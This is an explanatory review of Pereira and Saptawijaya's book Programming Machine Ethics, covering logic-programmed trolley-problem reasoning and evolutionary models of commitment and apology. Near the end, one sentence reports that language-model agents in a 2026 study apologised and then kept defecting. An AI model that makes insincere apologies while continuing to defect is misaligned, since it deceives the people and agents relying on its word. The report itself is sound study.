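# Programming Machine Ethics (2016) by Pereira and Saptawijaya: what the book argues and how it has been judged

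## What is the book, and what problem did it set out to solve?

*Programming Machine Ethics* is a 2016 book by the computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya on how to write computer programs that reason about right and wrong. It belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to give machines a capacity for moral decisions, as distinct from the ethics of how people use machines. Pereira and Saptawijaya mainly use logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and if-then rules and the computer derives answers to queries from them. A shorter part on groups uses evolutionary game theory, the study of which strategies spread in a population when individuals copy the successful ones more often.

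The book grew out of a practical worry that machines increasingly act on their own and in groups, among other machines and among people, while ethics and legislation lag behind. Pereira and Saptawijaya describe this worry in *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, a 2015 chapter that covers much of the same ground. A machine that acts without a person approving each step needs some way of ruling actions out. Pereira and Saptawijaya also want to help people understand ethical theories better by building and testing computational models of them. Researchers still define the field in much the same way. For example, *Computational Machine Ethics*, by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), describes it as integrating moral philosophy into an agent's decision-making process.

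Pereira and Saptawijaya divide machine ethics into what they call the individual and collective realms. The individual realm covers moral reasoning within one agent, and the collective realm covers how moral norms emerge in a population, whose members may be very simple. They note that individual moral thinking and shared norms evolved together in humans, and they want machine ethics to connect the two as well.

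### The authors and the plan of the book

Springer published the book in February 2016 as volume 26 of its series Studies in Applied Philosophy, Epistemology and Rational Ethics (SAPERE). It has 175 pages and a foreword by Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher whose work on ethical codes Pereira and Saptawijaya had discussed the year before. Pereira is a retired professor at Universidade Nova de Lisboa, where he founded a centre for artificial intelligence and directed it from 1993 to 2008. Saptawijaya teaches at Universitas Indonesia and took his doctorate at Pereira's university. His thesis, *Machine ethics via logic programming* (2015), had already developed the new programming techniques and tried them on moral examples. The contributions it lists match chapters 5, 6 and 8 of the book almost one for one.

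The eleven chapters fall into two parts and a coda:

- Chapter 1 opens the book, and in chapter 2 Pereira and Saptawijaya survey earlier work on the individual realm.
- Chapter 3, *Significant moral facets amenable to logic programming*, picks out ideas from moral philosophy and psychology: when an action is permissible, how intuition and deliberation interact in moral judgement, and what part "what if" thinking plays.
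- Chapter 4, *Representing morality in logic programming*, sets out the notation and matches features of logic programming to those ideas.
- Chapter 5 covers tabling, which means storing answers that the program has already computed so that it can reuse them.
- Chapter 6, *Counterfactuals in logic programming*, gives a procedure for evaluating counterfactuals, statements of what would have followed had something been otherwise.
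- Chapter 7, *Logic programming systems affording morality experiments*, describes three programs. ACORDA and Probabilistic EPA already existed. QUALM is new.
- Chapter 8, *Modeling morality using logic programming*, applies the three programs to moral examples.
- Chapters 9 and 10 take up the collective realm.
- Chapter 11 holds the conclusions and plans for further work.

The book is unevenly divided. Chapter 8 ends on page 137, which leaves 38 pages for the last three chapters. Chapter 5, on storing and reusing answers, is longer than chapter 8, which contains the moral examples, and Pereira and Saptawijaya say the counterfactual procedure in chapter 6 has general uses and is not specific to morality. A reader interested in the ethics will spend a lot of time on programming technique. This seems to have been intentional. In a public talk, *From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality*,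 Pereira (2021) called it a book of "technical incursions" and referred listeners to a 2020 book for the non-technical issues.

### Earlier attempts to program ethics

Researchers have approached the problem top-down, by applying stated moral principles to cases, and bottom-up, by having the machine learn or evolve its behaviour from cases. Jeremy, an advice program by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, is almost entirely top-down, while the neural networks that the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained on examples of killing and letting die are bottom-up. Pereira and Saptawijaya describe both in their 2015 chapter, along with most of the work in between.

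Jeremy takes its principle from Jeremy Bentham, for whom the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure, net of displeasure. For each person whom an act would affect, the program takes the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure, its duration and its probability. It multiplies the three and adds up the results:

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

The act with the highest total is the right one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank remark has a 0.9 chance of hurting a colleague at intensity −2 for one day, and a 0.5 chance of benefiting her at intensity +1 for ten days. The remark scores −1.8 + 5 = 3.2. Silence scores 0, so Jeremy recommends the remark. The sum cannot forbid any act outright, because a large enough gain for some people outweighs any harm to others.

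Jeremy's designers later extended the formula to cover W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, in which each of several basic duties binds unless a weightier one conflicts with it. Two further systems, MedEthEx and EthEl, rest on Ross's theory. MedEthEx advises on medical dilemmas, and EthEl reminds elderly patients to take their medication and notifies an overseer if they refuse. A list of duties doesn't settle which one wins in a given conflict, so the designers used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for general if-then rules to fit examples with known answers. Both systems therefore combine top-down duties with a bottom-up method of weighing them. The Andersons also installed EthEl on a Nao, a small humanoid robot that can bring patients their medication.

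Bruce McLaren's TruthTeller and SIROCCO use casuistry, or reasoning from one case to another. TruthTeller describes the ethical and practical similarities and differences between two dilemmas. SIROCCO takes a single dilemma and retrieves similar cases and relevant ethical principles, but like TruthTeller it leaves the verdict to a person.

Guarini trained simple recurrent networks (a type suited to sequences) on moral cases and then had them classify new ones. His purpose was philosophical. A network that can sort unseen cases without anyone having written a principle into it interests both generalists, who hold that moral judgement depends on principles, and particularists, who deny it. But someone who wants to know why the network classified a case as it did will find only numerical weights, with no stated reason.

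Other researchers expressed the principles as logical formulas. Thomas Powers considered three ways of giving a machine Kant's categorical imperative, the demand that one act only on a maxim one could will as a universal law. If the imperative is only a test of consistency, a deontic logic (a logic of obligation and permission) is enough. If it requires common-sense practical reasoning, the machine needs a non-monotonic logic, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. If it is about coherence among one's maxims, the right model is something like belief revision. As far as Pereira and Saptawijaya could tell, none of this had been implemented.

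Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello built a system that used a deontic logic with a utilitarian basis to choose among candidate ethical codes. It looked for a proof that the desired moral outcome follows from a given code. For SophoLab, Vincent Wiegel started from a standard design for software agents, in which an agent acts on its beliefs, desires and intentions, and added a logic of obligation, knowledge and action. He used SophoLab to experiment with negative moral commands and to study two kinds of utilitarianism, one judging individual acts by their consequences and the other judging rules by theirs.

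### Facts, rules and "not"

Logic programming is a narrower and more practical tool than the logics of Powers or Bringsjord. In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, a condensed report of the book, Saptawijaya and Pereira define a logic program as a set of rules of the form H ← B, read as "H is true if B is true". B is usually several conditions separated by commas, which mean "and". If B is empty, the rule is a fact, and H is true unconditionally. Capital letters stand for variables. In their example of a rule, a man is the father of any child whose mother he is married to.

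That rule is wrong about stepfathers. Many moral rules have the same defect, in that they hold in the usual case and fail in some others, and logic programming handles it with the word "not". Here is the authors' rule with an exception added, below two facts:

```
married(tom, ann).
mother_of(ann, joe).
father(X,Z) ← married(X,Y), mother_of(Y,Z), not stepfather(X,Z).
```

Suppose a user asks whether father(tom, joe) is true. The computer matches the query to the left side of the rule, which sets X to tom and Z to joe. It looks for a Y whom Tom is married to, finds ann in the first line, and confirms from the second line that Ann is Joe's mother. It then tries to prove the exception, stepfather(tom, joe), finds no fact or rule that proves it, and counts the "not" as satisfied, so the answer is yes. If the user adds stepfather(tom, joe) as a fact on a fourth line, the same query fails without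 any change to the rule.

So "not" here means "this program offers no proof of it", which is weaker than "it is false". This is convenient for ethics because a rule about keeping promises, for example, can end with "not excused", and the programmer can add excuses one at a time as they come up. The drawback is that the program treats a missing fact the same way as a false one. If nobody has entered the fact that a worker is standing on a railway track, the program will treat the track as empty.

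Rules that refer to each other through "not", such as "go left if not go right" and "go right if not go left", have two standard interpretations. The stable model semantics gives this pair two models, or consistent sets of conclusions, one in which the agent goes left and one in which it goes right. The well-founded semantics gives it a single model, in which both statements have a third truth value, undefined. Pereira and Saptawijaya use both semantics in programs that rely on abduction, which here means finding a set of assumptions, usually possible actions, that would make a goal true without breaking any constraint. They base this search on the well-founded semantics because it lets the computer consider only the actions relevant to the goal. They can then use stable models to work out what would follow from each set of actions found.

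### Why the authors chose logic programming

Logic programming is attractive in large part because it can express rules with exceptions, and an agent may have to adopt a new moral rule that overrides one it already follows. It is also mature. By 2016 it had decades of theory behind it and working systems that anyone could run, whereas Powers's Kantian machine had no implementation. The authors also cite Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, who argued in a 2011 book that it suits machine ethics. His support is less independent than it looks, because Saptawijaya and Pereira say he was writing "on the heels of our work".

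Logic programming also provides reasons that a person can inspect. A logic program derives each answer from a particular chain of rules and facts, as with Tom and Joe, and a person can dispute any link in that chain. Pereira and Saptawijaya want an agent that offers arguments for its moral decisions, and a derivation is close to an argument. Guarini's networks provide no equivalent, and Jeremy provides only a sum as justification.

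Pereira and Saptawijaya base their claim to novelty on features of logic programming that others had not used. Saptawijaya concedes in his thesis that some earlier work in machine ethics already used logic programming systems. MedEthEx and EthEl learned their rules with one branch of logic programming, and another project used answer set programming, a close relative built on stable models. But he argues that these projects had not used the reasoning features that seem essential to moral thought. The features Pereira and Saptawijaya list include abduction, integrity constraints (rules stating what must never hold), preferences among the options that survive those constraints, updating, probabilities and counterfactuals. Each of these existed before the book or has a counterpart elsewhere. Pereira and Saptawijaya's contribution is to improve several of them, combine them and apply them to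 moral examples.

This is a good argument that logic programming can do the job, but a weaker one that it does the job better than a deontic logic would. There is also a selection effect, since the authors searched the literature for viewpoints "close to LP-based reasoning" (Chapter 3), where LP means logic programming. They picked moral ideas that resemble rules with exceptions, so they could expect a language of rules with exceptions to express them well. Their success is little evidence of how well logic programming would handle the parts of morality they passed over, such as good character or the judgement needed to see what kindness requires in a particular situation.

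Saptawijaya and Pereira aim to show that the features of logic programming can, in combination, express different moral views, and that their prototypes return the verdicts the literature attaches to each view. By that standard, a program succeeds if it forbids what its doctrine forbids, even if the doctrine is mistaken. QUALM can apply two doctrines that give different verdicts on a case in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one man and saves five people. Saptawijaya and Pereira state that they are not trying to defend the views they chose or resolve the dilemmas that go with them, since philosophers themselves disagree, and they leave to others the question of which doctrine a real machine should follow.

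## How does the book turn a moral judgement into a program?

### The trolley cases

The case on which the two doctrines disagree is a trolley problem, one of a family of moral puzzles that goes back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In each puzzle a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track in time, and someone nearby can save them at the cost of one life. Pereira and Saptawijaya rely mostly on three versions:

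- Bystander: Hank can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill a man who is standing there.
- Footbridge: Ian is on a bridge over the track, next to a heavy man. If he shoves the man off, the man's body will stop the trolley, and the man will die.
- Loop: Ned can divert the trolley onto a side track that loops back to the main track. A heavy man is standing on the loop, and the trolley will kill him, but his body will keep it from reaching the five.

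The doctrine of double effect allows some harms that are side effects of achieving a greater good, but forbids harm used as a means to that good. It allows Hank to throw the switch, which kills a man on the side track, because the five would be just as safe if that track were empty. It forbids Ian to shove the heavy man, because he would be using the man's body to stop the trolley. For the same reason, it forbids Ned to divert the trolley.

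The philosopher Michael Otsuka, whose work Pereira and Saptawijaya cite in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, says most moral philosophers think that Ned may divert the trolley. Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to allow for this view. She distinguishes acting in order that a harm occurs, which the doctrine forbids, from acting because it will occur, which may be permissible. Ned diverts the trolley to get it away from the five. This creates a new problem, since the trolley could come round the loop and hit them anyway, but the man already standing there would stop it. Ned therefore acts because the trolley will hit the man but, on Kamm's view, not in order that it hit him.

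The distinction is easier to see in a variant called Loop-Push, in which the loop is empty and the agent would have to throw the switch and also push a heavy man onto the loop. The only purpose of the push is to have the trolley hit him, so both doctrines forbid it.

### Constraints first, then preferences

The book's first method runs in ACORDA and uses abduction, with the possible actions as the assumptions. The program assumes each action in turn, derives what would follow, and then filters the resulting scenarios twice. These are the rules for Hank's switch, with explanations after the percent signs:

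```
expect(throwing_switch) <- side_track.            % an option if a side track exists
turn_side <- consider(throwing_switch).           % the trolley turns
kill(1) <- human(X), on_side(X), turn_side.       % it kills whoever is there
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) <- turn_side, kill(N).  % ending: five saved, N killed
```

The label "ni_kill" marks a killing as not intentional. Another few rules cover Hank's alternative, watching, which leads to the ending "die(5)".

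The first filter is an integrity constraint, "falsum <- intentional_killing", where "falsum" stands for falsehood. ACORDA discards any scenario that contains an intentional killing. Under double effect, a killing is intentional if the ending is labelled "i_kill". Neither of Hank's options has that label, so both survive. The second filter is a preference for fewer deaths. It compares five deaths with one and eliminates watching, which leaves throwing the switch. If the numbers are equal, the preference eliminates the action and keeps the omission, so the program would not divert a trolley just to swap one victim for another.

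In Footbridge, an ending gets the label "i_kill" if the thing that stops the trolley is human. Shoving the man therefore violates the constraint, and ACORDA discards that scenario before it counts any deaths, which leaves watching as the only option. The answer would be the same with five thousand people on the track, whereas Jeremy's sum would favour the shove once enough people were on it. Pereira and Saptawijaya also tried a version with a heavy rock on the bridge beside the man. The program then chose to shove the rock, which saves everyone.

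To apply the doctrine of triple effect instead, Pereira and Saptawijaya redefine intentional killing to cover only outcomes in which the agent has placed the man on the track. ACORDA now throws the switch if a man is already standing on the loop, but does not intervene if the loop is empty and a man could be pushed onto it. The programmer labels the outcomes case by case, so much of the moral analysis is done before the program runs.

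### Quick and deliberate judgement

Saptawijaya and Pereira connect the two filters with the dual-process model in psychology, which holds that moral judgement comes from an automatic, emotional system and a slower, deliberate one. Its best-known advocate, the psychologist Joshua Greene, argues in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* that consequentialist judgements, which rank acts by their results, come from more "cognitive" processes, while deontology, the ethics of rules and duties, is largely rationalization. Saptawijaya and Pereira match the constraint to the quick reaction against using a person as a means. They match the preference for fewer deaths to deliberation, because the program has to work out the consequences of each option before comparing them.

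The mapping is loose because ACORDA also has to work out consequences to apply the constraint, since it must derive the ending before it can classify a killing as intentional. The real difference is that the constraint checks one scenario at a time, while the preference compares several. This distinction is useful in ethics, but it gives no reason to think that the constraint is quick or emotional.

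Pereira and Saptawijaya also want ACORDA's verdicts to agree with most people's, so they cite a web survey. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) collected answers from about 5,000 visitors to their site, who came from 120 countries but mostly from English-speaking ones. Each visitor read three dilemmas and a control case in which nobody had to die, and judged whether the act in each was permissible. The researchers compared only people's first answers, to keep one case from influencing another. Their cases closely resembled the book's. In one, a man named Oscar can turn the trolley towards a heavy object with a person standing in front of it. The object stops the trolley, so the person's death is a side effect.

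| Case in the survey | Judged permissible | Double effect | Triple effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denise, a passenger, turns the train onto a side track (as in Bystander) | 89% | permits | permits |
| Frank shoves a heavy man (Footbridge) | 11% | forbids | forbids |
| Ned diverts the trolley towards a heavy man (Loop) | 56% | forbids | permits |
| Oscar diverts it towards a heavy object with a man in front | 72% | permits | permits |

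The first two results are consistent with both doctrines, but they could also reflect a dislike of physical contact, or of creating a new threat instead of redirecting an old one. Ned and Oscar are a better test because both throw a switch, and their cases differ only in whether the victim is used as a means. Hauser and colleagues take the 16-percentage-point gap as evidence that people use double effect.

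Loop is awkward for Pereira and Saptawijaya, though, because they define an appropriate decision as one that conforms to the majority's, and the majority said that Ned may divert the trolley, which double effect forbids. The ACORDA paper lists Loop as impermissible, following a summary of survey results by John Mikhail, one of Hauser's co-authors. In their 2015 chapter, Pereira and Saptawijaya instead count the Hauser survey as evidence for triple effect. The survey can support both readings because it measures what share of people accept an act, whereas ACORDA returns a single verdict. A program that permits Ned's act matches the judgement of 56% of people but cannot represent the other 44%, or the fact that Oscar's act seems more acceptable.

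The survey also found that people are poor at explaining their judgements. Of those who permitted Denise's act, forbade Frank's and gave a usable explanation, 70% failed to name any factual difference between the cases that would account for their answers. This fits another view that Saptawijaya and Pereira discuss, which competes with Greene's and holds that people apply moral rules without being aware of them. If that view is right, an explicit constraint could be a fair model of what people do, even though few of them could state it.

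### Testing for means with "what if"

In ACORDA, the programmer has to label a killing as intentional. The counterfactual method, which runs in QUALM, determines whether it is intentional from rules about what causes what. Suppose an agent performs an act to achieve a goal, and the act also causes some harm. QUALM evaluates the statement "if the harm had not occurred, the goal would have failed". If the statement is true, the harm was a means to the goal and the doctrine of double effect forbids the act. Otherwise, the harm was a side effect.

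An ordinary if-then rule is not enough to evaluate such a statement. In classical logic a conditional with a false "if" part is automatically true, so every counterfactual would pass. The computer scientist Judea Pearl solved this problem with a procedure in three steps, which Pereira and Saptawijaya adapt in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*:

1. Abduction: find assumptions that explain what actually happened, and hold them fixed as background.
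2. Intervention: force the "if" part to be true, and leave everything else alone except what depends on it.
3. Prediction: check whether the "then" part follows.

Pearl's version gives the probability that the "then" part would have been true. Pereira and Saptawijaya's version drops the probabilities and only judges whether the statement is valid, because, they argue, people do not naturally calculate probabilities when they reason about what would have happened.

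They illustrate the procedure with a forest fire. A storm brings lightning and blows dry leaves to the ground, and together these start a fire, though a barbecue could also start one. To test the counterfactual "without the lightning, there would have been no fire", the program first explains the fire, for example by a storm and no barbecue. It then blocks the lightning but keeps the storm and the fallen leaves. No remaining rule leads to a fire, so the counterfactual is valid. If the explanation also includes a barbecue, the forest burns anyway and the counterfactual fails. The result therefore depends on which explanation the program uses in the first step, and Pereira and Saptawijaya leave that choice to further constraints or preferences.

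To carry out an intervention, QUALM adds a condition to each rule that could produce the event, so that a temporary fact can disable the rule. It dates this fact just after the original event. If the lightning struck at time 1 and the present is time 2, the intervention takes effect at time 1.01, and a further update at 1.02 can cancel it. This lets QUALM compute what would follow from a different past without deleting any rules.

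### The foggy Loop

The book's most instructive example applies this test to a Loop case in fog. The agent can see only part of the side track and takes it to be straight. This is the program, again with explanations added:

```
run_sidetrack(X) ← divert(X).                   % diverting sends X down the side track
hit(X,Y) ← run_sidetrack(X), on_sidetrack(Y).   % X hits whatever is there
save_from(X) ← sidetrack(straight), run_sidetrack(X).        % straight: diverting is enough
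save_from(X) ← sidetrack(loop), hit(X,Y), heavy_enough(Y).   % loop: something must stop X
sidetrack(straight) ← foggy.                    % what the agent believes in fog
sidetrack(loop) ← not foggy.                    % what it believes in clear air
foggy.   on_sidetrack(man).   heavy_enough(man).
```

The goal is save_from(trolley), and the harm is hit(trolley, man). QUALM first finds that the assumption divert(trolley) explains both. It then blocks hit(trolley, man) and, finally, checks whether the five still survive. Because of the fog, the program derives sidetrack(straight). The first save_from rule needs only that and a trolley on the side track, so the five survive without the collision. The counterfactual "if the trolley had not hit the man, the five would have died" is therefore not valid, and double effect permits the act, just as in Bystander.

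Then the fog lifts, and the agent updates the program with "not foggy". QUALM derives sidetrack(loop), and only the second save_from rule can now apply. That rule requires the trolley to hit something heavy enough to stop it, so if the collision is blocked, the five die. The counterfactual is now valid, so double effect forbids the same act.

A single fact has reversed the verdict without anyone relabelling the killing. The track itself has not changed, since the two sidetrack rules describe what the agent believes. Saptawijaya and Pereira say that they evaluate these counterfactuals from the point of view of the person who acts. The agent can therefore defend its decision afterwards by pointing out that diverting was permissible given what it knew, and that doing nothing would not have saved the five even if it had known about the loop.

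The agent could also appeal to triple effect, which Pereira and Saptawijaya illustrate by extending the story. The man on the loop turns out to be too light to stop the trolley, so the agent pushes a heavy cart onto the track, not knowing that a heavy man is inside. The trolley hits the heavy man too. QUALM evaluates "if the agent had not pushed the man, the trolley would not have hit him" and finds it not valid, because the agent put him on the track by pushing the cart. On this basis triple effect excuses the agent. The example is inconsistent, however, because Pereira and Saptawijaya say that hitting the heavy man was necessary to save the five, but their rules make the cart heavy enough to stop the trolley on its own. By those rules his death is already a side effect, and the agent doesn't need triple effect.

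### Jurors, a robot and Scanlon's contractualism

Saptawijaya and Pereira draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon when they appeal to triple effect as an exception to double effect. Scanlon's contractualism judges acts by principles that others could not reasonably reject. In *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, they take from it the idea that moral principles have exceptions, and that a person justifies an exception by giving reasons that start from common ground.

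In one example, a jury must decide whether Ian deliberately shoved a man off the footbridge. Nobody saw it happen, and the jury knows only that the man died on the track and that Ian was on the bridge. The example runs in Probabilistic EPA, which attaches probabilities to the evidence. Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira give the figures in *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty*. The probability that Ian shoved the man on purpose is 0.97 if he was not running and the bridge was not slippery, 0.55 if he was running but the bridge was not slippery, 0.45 if he was not running but the bridge was slippery, and 0.05 if he was running and the bridge was slippery. Before any evidence comes in, the probability that he was running is 0.4, as is the probability that the bridge was slippery. The program returns "guilty" if the probability of a deliberate shove is above 0.95, "not guilty" if it is below 0.6, and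 no verdict in between.

If the jury learns only that the bridge was not slippery, the probability is an average over whether Ian was running:

0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.80

(The paper prints 0.79.) At this point the program's output is that more evidence is needed, though a real criminal court would acquit because guilt has not been proved beyond reasonable doubt. If the jury then learns that Ian was not running, the figure rises to 0.97 and the verdict is guilty. If it learns that he was running, the figure falls to 0.55 and the verdict is not guilty. With no evidence about either matter, the same inputs give 0.597, which is just low enough for a not guilty verdict. In Scanlon's terms, the 0.95 standard is the common ground, and each new piece of evidence is a reason that may defeat the previous verdict.

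Han and colleagues also add probabilities to Bystander, but less successfully. They suppose that the five people may help one another off the track, so each has a 0.64 chance of dying if Hank does nothing. The program multiplies five deaths by the probability that all five die, 0.107, and gets about 0.5. Because this is less than the one death the switch would cause, the program recommends doing nothing. But the calculation leaves out every outcome in which only some of the five die. The expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, so a preference for fewer deaths should favour the switch.

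The other example is a story about a robot that must rescue a princess from a castle. The robot has to fight one of two guards, a giant spider or a human ninja. Its moral rules change as the story goes on. Its chance of surviving is 0.4 against the spider and 0.7 against the ninja, and it counts a fight as survivable if that chance is above 0.6.

At first the robot has no active moral rule and does not attempt a rescue. It then adopts a "utilitarian" rule, under which it must save the princess by fighting a guard it can survive, and it chooses the ninja. The name is odd, since the rule is based only on the robot's own survival and not on everyone's welfare. Next the princess objects to killing humans and imposes a "Gandhi" rule against fighting the ninja. The robot gives up because it would not survive any fight it is still allowed to choose. Finally she imposes a "knight" rule, under which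 the robot must save her regardless of its own survival, so it fights the spider and loses.

Pereira and Saptawijaya present this as an exchange of justifications in Scanlon's sense, with the princess's demands as exceptions to the robot's rule. The robot can give a reason at each stage, but neither program tests whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, which is the central question in Scanlon's theory. The jury's threshold is fixed in advance, and the robot accepts whatever rule the princess switches on, including one that leads to its death.

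### What stored answers add

The robot story also shows the use of tabling. When the robot first decides to fight the ninja, QUALM stores that decision. When the princess forbids the fight, QUALM retrieves the decision, finds that it conflicts with her demand, and rejects it without repeating the search that produced it. If a stored decision is compatible with the new situation, the program can reuse it and work only on the new goals.

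Saptawijaya and Pereira see this as a second way to model the two systems of moral psychology. Looking up a stored decision resembles intuition, working out a new one resembles deliberation, and an agent that does both at once shows the two cooperating. This is more plausible than the mapping in ACORDA, because retrieval is faster than a fresh search. It also fits the common experience of reasoning through a problem once and later knowing the answer immediately. But it departs from Greene's model, in which quick responses typically forbid using people as means. QUALM stores whatever its current rules produce, and the robot's stored decision to kill the ninja came from the rule that Saptawijaya and Pereira call utilitarian.

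## How does the book explain morality in groups?

ACORDA and QUALM apply principles that a programmer has written down. In the part of the book on groups, Pereira and Saptawijaya ask how a population could arrive at a norm that nobody programmed. Each agent follows a fixed strategy in a game, such as "always cooperate", but occasionally switches to the strategy of an agent who is doing better. Any norms emerge from these interactions, so "top-down" describes only the first part of the book. Pereira did the underlying research with The Anh Han, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts.

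### Why defection spreads

The basic game is the prisoner's dilemma, which Han and Pereira explain in *Evolutionary Machine Ethics Synopsis* with two prisoners who can each confess or stay silent. If both stay silent, each serves six years, and if both confess, each serves eight. If only one confesses, he serves two years and the other serves ten. Confessing therefore saves a prisoner four years if the other stays silent and two years if the other confesses. So both confess, and each serves two years more than if both had stayed silent.

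For populations, the researchers mostly use a version in which cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 2. These are the player's own scores:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 2 | 0 |

Suppose a fraction *x* of the population cooperates and everyone meets partners at random. A cooperator scores 2*x* − 1 on average and a defector scores 2*x*, which is always one point more. Copying therefore favours defection until everyone scores 0, although everyone would score 1 if all cooperated.

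The copying itself is noisy. In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (2013), Han, Pereira and colleagues simulate 100 individuals. One individual, A, compares its score with that of another, B, and adopts B's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(score of B − score of A)))

They set β, the strength of selection, to 0.1. If B is one point ahead, A copies B with a probability of only about 0.525, but this slight bias adds up over many comparisons. Individuals also occasionally switch strategy at random. These mutations are so rare that one strategy usually takes over the population before the next mutation, and the researchers report the fraction of time each strategy makes up the whole population.

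### Recognising intentions

An agent can protect cooperation by predicting what its partner will do. In the models that Pereira and Saptawijaya summarise, an agent's intention is its next move, to cooperate or defect. The predicting agent, or recogniser, estimates its partner's next move with a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities that it updates on new evidence. The evidence includes current signals and the two players' history, including how the recogniser's own past defections may have affected the partner. In another version, the recogniser learns from a record of earlier games to identify its partner's strategy.

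Han and Pereira report that recognisers beat the best-known strategies for repeated games. These include tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move, and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move that went well and changes one that went badly. Recognisers still won, and increased cooperation, when players made mistakes and when recognition reduced their payoff.

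An agent can't confidently predict a partner's intention at a first meeting or when the partner behaves erratically, because it has too little evidence. It can then ask for a commitment instead. Agents that did this only when they were unsure of a partner's intention made cooperation easier to establish, especially when commitments took a lot of resources to arrange and cooperation was very valuable.

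### Proposing a commitment

In the commitment model, a proposer offers a deal before a single round of the game and pays a cost, ε, to arrange it. If the partner accepts and then defects, the partner must pay the proposer compensation, δ. If the partner refuses, they don't play, and both score 0. Proposers face three kinds of uncooperative player:

- Defectors refuse the deal.
- Fakers accept it and then defect.
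- Free-riders accept it and cooperate, but never propose a deal themselves, and defect if nobody offers one.

Take the scores in the table above and an arrangement cost of 0.25. When a proposer meets a faker, the proposer scores −1 + δ − 0.25 and the faker scores 2 − δ. When two proposers meet, only one has to pay for the deal, so each averages 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. Two fakers score 0. Here are the results for three levels of compensation:

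| Compensation | Proposer against faker | Faker against proposer | Proposer's average, half the population fakers | Faker's average, same population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.75 | −2 | 1.81 | −1 |

With compensation of 1, faking pays. With compensation of 1.5, the faker still comes out ahead when the two meet, but the proposer does better overall because proposers cooperate with one another and fakers don't. Han and colleagues give the general condition for proposers to have the advantage over fakers, where *b* is the benefit of cooperation to the partner and *c* its cost:

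δ > c + 3ε/4

Here that comes to about 1.19. Once compensation is well above the threshold, raising it further makes almost no difference. Han and Pereira conclude that contracts don't need extreme penalties for small breaches.

Compensation does not deter free-riders, since they never break a deal. A free-rider scores 1 against a proposer, who scores only 0.75 after paying for the deal. Proposers can withstand this as long as ε < 2(b − c)/3, or about 0.67 in this example. Above that limit, free-riders take over, and cooperation collapses because they defect against each other. Han and colleagues suggest that proposers insist on sharing the arrangement cost with their partners, which triples the limit to 2(b − c).

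A later paper, *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, makes free-riders look less harmful, using a model in which several strategies can coexist. If proposers cannot tell beforehand who will accept a deal, they need an alliance with the acceptors to isolate the defectors. If they can tell, they can succeed on their own.

Han and colleagues also compare commitment with punishing defectors afterwards, without any prior deal. Punishment has to take about 14 points from its target to produce as much cooperation as commitments that take few points to arrange. But punishment works better when deals take many points to arrange, because it also reaches the free-riders.

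The model's weak point is enforcement. Han and colleagues allow for fakers who sometimes avoid paying compensation, in which case the expected compensation has to reach the threshold. In the example, compensation of 4 would have to be collected at least 30% of the time. But they don't explain who collects it. A population that can reliably make cheats pay already has something like a court, or at least a shared norm about promises, and a theory of how morality emerged should explain those too.

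### Apologising

Mistakes matter more when the same players meet repeatedly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they can keep taking turns defecting. An apology can stop this. In these models, a player apologizes by compensating the injured partner by an amount γ.

Apology achieves little without a prior commitment. Han, Pereira and colleagues found in *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?* that apologies are rare in uncommitted relationships. Some players accept apologies but do not apologise themselves, which removes the benefit of apologising.

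*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) studies commitments that cover a series of rounds, ten on average. In its noisiest main setting, each player makes the wrong move 10% of the time, so at least one of the two slips in 19% of rounds. If any slip ended the agreement, only about one agreement in eight would survive ten rounds. Without apologies, the most successful players propose a deal, keep it, and defect for the rest of the game once it breaks. Even so, a population with these vengeful proposers cooperates more than one without commitments.

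Apology raises cooperation further if the apologiser loses a suitable number of points. Suppose a player defects on purpose every round and apologises each time. If each apology takes away 0.8 points, the player makes 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 a round, which is more than the 1 point for honest cooperation. If it takes away 1.5, the player makes only 0.5. An apology therefore has to take away more points than cooperating would have. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found that apology works best when this loss is also smaller than the compensation for ending the deal. If the loss is too small, insincere apologisers take over and there is less cooperation than with revenge alone. If it is far too large, players go back to revenge.

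Language-model agents provide a recent example of easy apologies. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), they played a game of this kind. Some apologised and then cooperated, but others apologised and kept defecting.

### The bridge between the two parts

Pereira and Saptawijaya propose joining the two halves of their work by having agents that reason with logic programs play in these populations and use that reasoning to adjust their strategies. The norms that emerged could then inform the rules for such agents, eventually including swarms of robots.

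Their 2015 chapter presents this mostly as a plan. Pereira and Saptawijaya had programs for single agents and separate simulations of populations, in which they gave some agents a built-in ability to recognise intentions, commit or apologise. An agent could replace its whole strategy with another, but it couldn't add a single rule from another agent to its own strategy. They describe adding single rules as a possible next step. They also leave open which findings about populations apply to small groups of agents that learn from one another, though other researchers had shown that some do.

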